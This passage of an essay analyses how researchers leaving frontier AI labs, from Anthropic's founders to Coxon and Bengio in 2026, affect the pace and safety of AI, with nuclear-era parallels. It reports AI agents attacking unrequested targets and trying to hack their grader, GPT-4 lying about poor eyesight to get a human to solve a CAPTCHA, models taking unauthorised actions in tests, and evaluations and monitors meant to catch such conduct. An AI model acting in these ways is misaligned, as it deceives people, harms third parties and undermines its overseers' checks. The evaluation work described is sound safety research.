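| 4 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 | 4 months | 0.8 months |

By this estimate, OpenAI, as the first serious rival to Google, sped up AI development by twice as much time as the third lab did. Later entrants matter less because someone else would probably have arrived soon anyway. The calculation leaves out that new rivals make the older labs hurry, which speeds up development, and that a spinout takes people away from its parent firm, which slows that firm down.

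The second effect may have been important in 2021. If Amodei's group had stayed, OpenAI would have kept the people who led its work on GPT-3. 龙 describes staff asking, as the seven announced their departure, who would train GPT-4. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. A larger model needed more time and computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the split slowed OpenAI down. Still, the group would probably have sped OpenAI up by staying, and its members had already lost their main arguments about making the company more careful.

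Of the likely alternatives to founding Anthropic, AI development would have been slowest if its founders had left the industry. OpenAI would still have lost their skills, no new lab would have used them, and ChatGPT might have come out a few months later. Anthropic therefore appears to have sped up development most when compared with this alternative.

Anthropic's founding looks best if another company would otherwise have taken its place, which is more plausible for later years than for early ones. Anthropic's first big investors probably would not have put the same money into an ordinary AI company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then giving large sums to AI safety, led a $580 million round in 2022. After ChatGPT, investors had many reasons to fund a rival to OpenAI, and Google, Meta and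 xAI were all competing. Without Anthropic, Amazon's billions would probably have gone to some other lab.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic had little effect on the pace of AI development before late 2022, and might even have slowed OpenAI. It then slightly hastened the release of ChatGPT. By 2026 it was speeding up development of the most capable models by roughly the several months that Amodei described, and perhaps by more if its rivals hurried in response. This is a judgement based on a few dates and one executive's remark. A speedup of a few months matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021, because the models are more dangerous and help to build their successors.

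### Rivals discuss slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that he thought a pause premature in 2023 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was now helping to improve AI across the industry. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

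Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recounts that Altman and Musk soon backed Amodei's proposal, Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House resisted it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, saw a contradiction in wanting a decisive American lead over China in a technology that might escape American control as well.

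The first joint agreement, the voluntary White House accord of September 29, had little to do with slowing down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covered internal controls and audits (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), which removed one answer to the labs' usual reason for not slowing down.

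The proposals became more specific in November. In the second part of his essay, Amodei suggested laws that would let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits only when they could show adequate safeguards.

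OpenAI suggested measuring that ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word, or piece of a word, are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. OpenAI also published its own models' scores, although labs normally guard such scores closely.

Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would respond in kind. Amodei devoted one sentence to it, which Zarkesh found dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Zarkesh also conceded that OpenAI might favour perplexity because it expected to do well under such a rule. Perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safety filters can change what a model does without improving its predictions.

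Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan gave the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that the measure is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push labs towards other kinds of training. These objections are reasonable, but they are also what Zarkesh had predicted, since every possible rule favours some lab and a company can always find a good argument against a rule that favours its rival.

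The rivalry seems to have helped the labs make proposals but made it harder for them to agree on one. Each company wants to appear at least as responsible as the other, which helps explain why Altman matched Amodei's promise of outside evaluators the day he made it, and why both labs published their perplexity scores within days. A binding rule would require each lab to trust the other when the evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost that trust.

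Having more labs also makes agreement harder because there are more relationships to maintain. Two companies have one, while the six that signed the accord have 15. Without Anthropic there would have been fewer, but perhaps also no head of a leading lab pressing for a slowdown. Pachocki's comments a few days before Amodei's essay suggest that OpenAI might have raised the idea itself, though probably with less urgency if it had been well ahead.

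So8res argues that if a company justifies building a dangerous technology by saying it can't stop the race, it has a greater duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances. Anthropic began to act on its own in November, when it delayed its next major training run. Only weeks earlier, its prospectus had made any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. In Gan's model, one lab that nearly stops achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, so the value of Anthropic's delay depends largely on whether OpenAI and Google do the same.

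## Departures that create no rival

People who leave a frontier lab without founding another add no new competitor, but they may still make their old employer more dangerous. In the earlier example of two labs that each have a 10% risk, suppose the loss of cautious staff raises one lab's risk to 13%. If those staff don't start a new lab, both labs must cut their risk by about 13% to return the industry's total risk to its original level. If they start a careful lab with a 4% risk, the two older labs must cut theirs by about 29%.

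Former employees can help bring about such a cut by testing models independently, warning the public, advising lawmakers or doing research elsewhere. Some people who left nuclear projects tried similar things decades ago, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

### Three engineers from General Electric

On February 2, 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from the nuclear division of General Electric (GE), which designed many of America's reactors. They had 54 years at the company between them, families to support and no immediate job prospects, according to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004). "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage," Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter.

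Time's *The San Jose Three* (1976) reported that the engineers had decided in December to leave and meant to work full time for a ballot measure to curb new reactors in California. A campaigner for the measure helped them stage the announcement for the greatest effect. GE replied that the three were a small fraction of its hundreds of nuclear engineers.

Congress gave the engineers a hearing within weeks. The first volume of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Investigation of Charges Relating to Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1976) runs to 1,037 pages. The committee also sent written questions to the government's expert panel on reactor safety, and the panel's chairman replied in April (Moeller, 1976, *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*). Robert Pollard, a federal reactor safety reviewer, also helped prompt the inquiry by resigning in protest the same month as the engineers.

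California's voters rejected the ballot measure in June by about two to one. Days earlier, the state had passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The federal government never has, and California has not approved a new reactor since. The resignations may have helped the law pass, but state legislators had already held hearings on nuclear power in late 1975, and many wanted an alternative to the ballot measure. The engineers did not cause the national collapse in reactor orders either. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, before anyone resigned.

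The three engineers then founded a consulting firm, MHB Technical Associates, which advised governments and the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a reactor accident. A Swedish government commission hired the firm to study the risks of the Barsebäck nuclear plant. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which had sponsored another study itself, called the methods and results of both studies valuable tools for regulators.

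Sweden later made Barsebäck's licence conditional on a system to filter radioactive material out of any gas released in an accident (Persson, 1985, *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck*). This requirement can't readily be credited to MHB, because the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came between the study and the requirement, and Sweden's energy minister also considered the plant's location near large towns. The firm's clearest achievement was to give a regulator a second opinion from people who knew how GE designed reactors.

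Bridenbaugh's doubts about one GE design, the Mark 1, returned to the news in 2011, when reactors of that type failed at Fukushima (Time's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted*). He had worried that the container around the reactor could not withstand the forces from a burst pipe. At Fukushima a tsunami cut off the power for cooling, so the disaster supports his general distrust of the design more than his specific prediction. Operators had strengthened their Mark 1 reactors in the meantime, but GE had begun studying the problem before he left, so his departure may not have led to those changes.

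### Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before the Allies did. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled agreeing not to tell his colleagues why. He let them think he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

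Rotblat left without protesting publicly, which in Hirschman's terms is exit without voice. His departure had no visible effect on the project. No other scientist is known to have left for reasons of conscience, and the first bomb exploded seven months later.

He began to speak out publicly afterwards. In 1955, using measurements of fallout from an American test, he showed that the hydrogen bomb produced far more radioactive material than the public had been led to believe. That July he chaired the press conference at which Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto against nuclear war, signed by Albert Einstein and nine others. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat spent many years running the conferences that followed, and in 1995 he and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

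The best-documented example of the conferences' influence concerns nuclear tests. Governments could not agree on how to detect secret underground tests, since a small explosion can resemble an earthquake. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic instruments, known as "black boxes", that would record tremors on each country's territory. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them.

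The two sides still disagreed about the number of inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, where they had set off more than 400 nuclear explosions, and this was a large gain for public health. But the treaty did not need the black boxes, because outsiders could already detect explosions in the open air. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout had also pushed governments towards it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled over the next 23 years.

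Rotblat's resignation gave him moral standing, but scientists did not have to resign to take part in Pugwash. Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, who had worked on the bomb until the end of the war, were also at the first conference. The participants all needed technical knowledge and some independence from their governments. The Soviet scientists had little independence, although their closeness to the Kremlin helped ideas reach it.

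### From OpenAI to METR

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, though not in protest, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to do theoretical research. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, joined him and built a team to test whether models had dangerous abilities. That team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let Barnes's team examine early versions. The researchers gave the model simple tools and checked whether it could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. It could not do these things reliably. In one exercise, though, it claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The team had no access to the final version and could not retrain the model to draw out hidden skills, so a good deal remained unknown.

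METR later gave the public a way to follow AI progress without relying on the labs. In March 2025 its researchers compared models with skilled people on software and reasoning tasks. They found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks took people, had doubled about every seven months for six years. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

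Christiano's departure led to METR, but he did not set out to create it, and the labs had to agree to its tests. Britain also set up a government team in 2023 that soon began testing models before release. Without METR, independent testing would probably have begun about a year later and depended more on governments.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access. In April 2025 METR said it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and saw little information about how the model reached its answers. Evaluators can depend on companies for money too. METR takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, and some decline. A company can put pressure on a paid evaluator without making threats, since both know the company can hire someone else next time.

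### The right to warn

Independent testers cannot look for a danger they do not suspect, so they need insiders who are free to speak. Thirteen current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous, sought that freedom in a June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, support open criticism, and let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees for going public if those channels failed.

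No leading lab accepted all of this. That October, OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns, but it had dropped its harshest exit terms before the letter appeared.

The closest match was California's SB 53, which requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to update them every month on what the company has done. It also protects those employees when they go to the authorities, but does not give them a general right to warn the public. It covers mainly people whose job is to manage risk, which would leave out many of those who train models.

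The signatories can claim some credit, since they showed that lab employees wanted whistleblower protection. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, testified before a US Senate committee that September. But SB 53's sponsor had put such protection in an earlier California bill before the letter came out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, turned to forecasting. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might escape human control within a few years. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May that he had read it, but it did not change what the government did. The administration's AI plan that July was mainly about winning the AI race.

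### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon reached far more people. He had trained AI models for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, before he announced his resignation in seven posts on September 8, 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the posts. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought recent incidents had made agreements between American labs more likely, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

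He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before he would have earned his first Anthropic shares. Giving up those shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He warned about what pressure would lead companies to do next, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors.

Gary Marcus is a critic of both the labs and predictions of doom. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argued that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

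Colleagues soon confirmed that testimony. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low, though, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

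paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post, attributes the thread's reach to these replies. By September 13 it had 169 million views, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation in 2024. Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they had kept private once they see others doing so. There is probably something in this, but the belief was not very private by then. More than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow AI development.

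Coxon's resignation clearly changed who was talking about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the debate spreading from specialists to lawmakers, investors and the public. The resignation's effect on the labs' actions is much less clear. Before Coxon left, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training because their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill for a pause.

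Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after the thread and told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He did not list Coxon's resignation among his reasons for changing his mind, though it may have affected the essay's timing and the welcome it received. On September 13, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "changed nothing", but it was too early to tell. In November, Anthropic delayed its next major training run, though by then there had been further incidents, and staff at both leading labs had their own doubts about releasing their strongest models.

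Public attention also fades. The thread got 115 million views within a day, about two-thirds of its total by September 13. Investors' fear passed quickly too, judging by the price they paid for Anthropic's shares that autumn. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, the company conceded little.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. The criticism is fair for most of Coxon's readers, who could not sign an agreement between labs or stop a training run. But he addressed his final post to researchers at the labs, who could do more, and asked them to call for different conditions rather than resign.

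### Benton's move

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's thread, which led him to explain his choice sooner than he had planned. Benton thought the world lacked the political will to slow AI down partly because outsiders could not see what was happening, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to automating AI research, and to report near misses as well as accidents. He also pointed out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could be sued under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

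He published this on September 11, the day before Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, so the blog post could hardly have prompted that decision. METR also already had an established record of testing Anthropic's models.

Benton's own contribution will show up later, if at all. Someone who has worked at a lab knows which questions its managers would rather avoid and where the relevant records are kept, but may find it harder to be tough on friends there. METR can reduce that problem by having people with no history at Anthropic review his work on the company, but it can't easily do without former lab employees, because few other people have the skills.

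### Bengio's appeal and LawZero

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, asked people at frontier labs who prioritize safety to leave. Bengio (2026) begins *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* by admitting that for years he dismissed warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thinks the same motive affects researchers at the labs.

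He argues that safety work inside companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the companies' wish to release the next model. He says each company claims that it alone would use superintelligence morally, but that none is prepared to build it safely. He also argues that employees have somewhere better to go, where they could work on safe AI without answering to shareholders.

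Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to put safety ahead of commercial demands (Bengio, *Introducing LawZero*). It started with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025), and a team of 15 researchers. The Decoder describes its main idea, "Scientist AI", as a system that answers questions honestly and shows its reasoning but does not act on its own. Such a system could check the plans of other companies' AI agents and flag dangerous ones. LawZero later extended the design so that the system could also act, and Bengio believes it could do so without losing its safety guarantees.

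By October 2026 Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, but only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Critics quoted in an interview by Wiblin (2026) doubted that the method was technically sound and thought it might arrive too late, because matching the leading models costs so much. LawZero may not have to match them if it builds only a checker, since checking a plan can be easier than making one. But a checker much less capable than the agent it monitors will miss things, and the companies would still have to choose to use it.

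Bengio has a plan to raise billions for LawZero. The money would help, but a well-funded organisation building its own capable agents would look increasingly like a frontier lab. OpenAI, like LawZero, began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that LawZero's board was there partly to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination". OpenAI's board had a similar duty, and the company's staff overruled it in five days.

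### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders. People who stay at the labs make the same point and add that someone worse might replace them if they left.

There is a strong case that current employees are better sources of information about a lab than people outside it. Hubinger and Marks could confirm Coxon's account with authority because they still worked at Anthropic. Even METR's team there had to leave out most of its best evidence when it published its first report. A former employee's knowledge of the newest models is out of date within months.

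But insiders often cannot share what they know and may come to see it as normal. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were concentrating on their work. Bengio quotes this as a reason to leave. Hubinger and Marks are evidence that not all insiders respond this way, although they spoke up only after someone had resigned.

Some work is also hard to do outside a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he moved in the opposite direction, leaving a foundation that funds AI safety research to help design Claude's character. Nobody outside Anthropic can decide what principles Claude learns. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the independent group Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even ten worried employees at a careless lab could introduce safeguards that need few resources, using methods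 that outsiders had developed for them. If he is right, insiders and outside researchers need each other, and an appeal that persuaded all the cautious employees to quit would leave the outside researchers with nobody to adopt their ideas.

Insiders can use a lab's resources only as far as their managers allow. OpenAI, for example, withheld computing power it had promised to its superalignment team. A researcher in that position might achieve more with a small budget of her own.

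The fear of worse replacements, which Benton reported among former colleagues, is a weaker argument for staying than it sounds. Suppose a safety researcher lowers her lab's risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, and her likely replacement would lower it by 0.06. Her departure then raises that lab's risk by only 0.04 points. If she joined an evaluator and lowered the risk at two similar labs by just over 0.02 points each, the industry would be safer. If the lab left her job empty, she would have to lower the risk by more than 0.05 points at each.

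OpenAI hired Leike after Amodei's group left but broke up his team after he resigned. How much safety work a lab loses when people leave therefore depends on whether it still wants the work done.

The effect of a departure also depends on the person's job. When someone who makes models more powerful leaves, the lab loses little safety work, and it may slow down if that person is hard to replace. Coxon had that kind of job, and Bengio's argument is strongest for people like him. But safety staff are the most likely to answer an appeal to those who "truly prioritize safety", and their departure can do the most harm.
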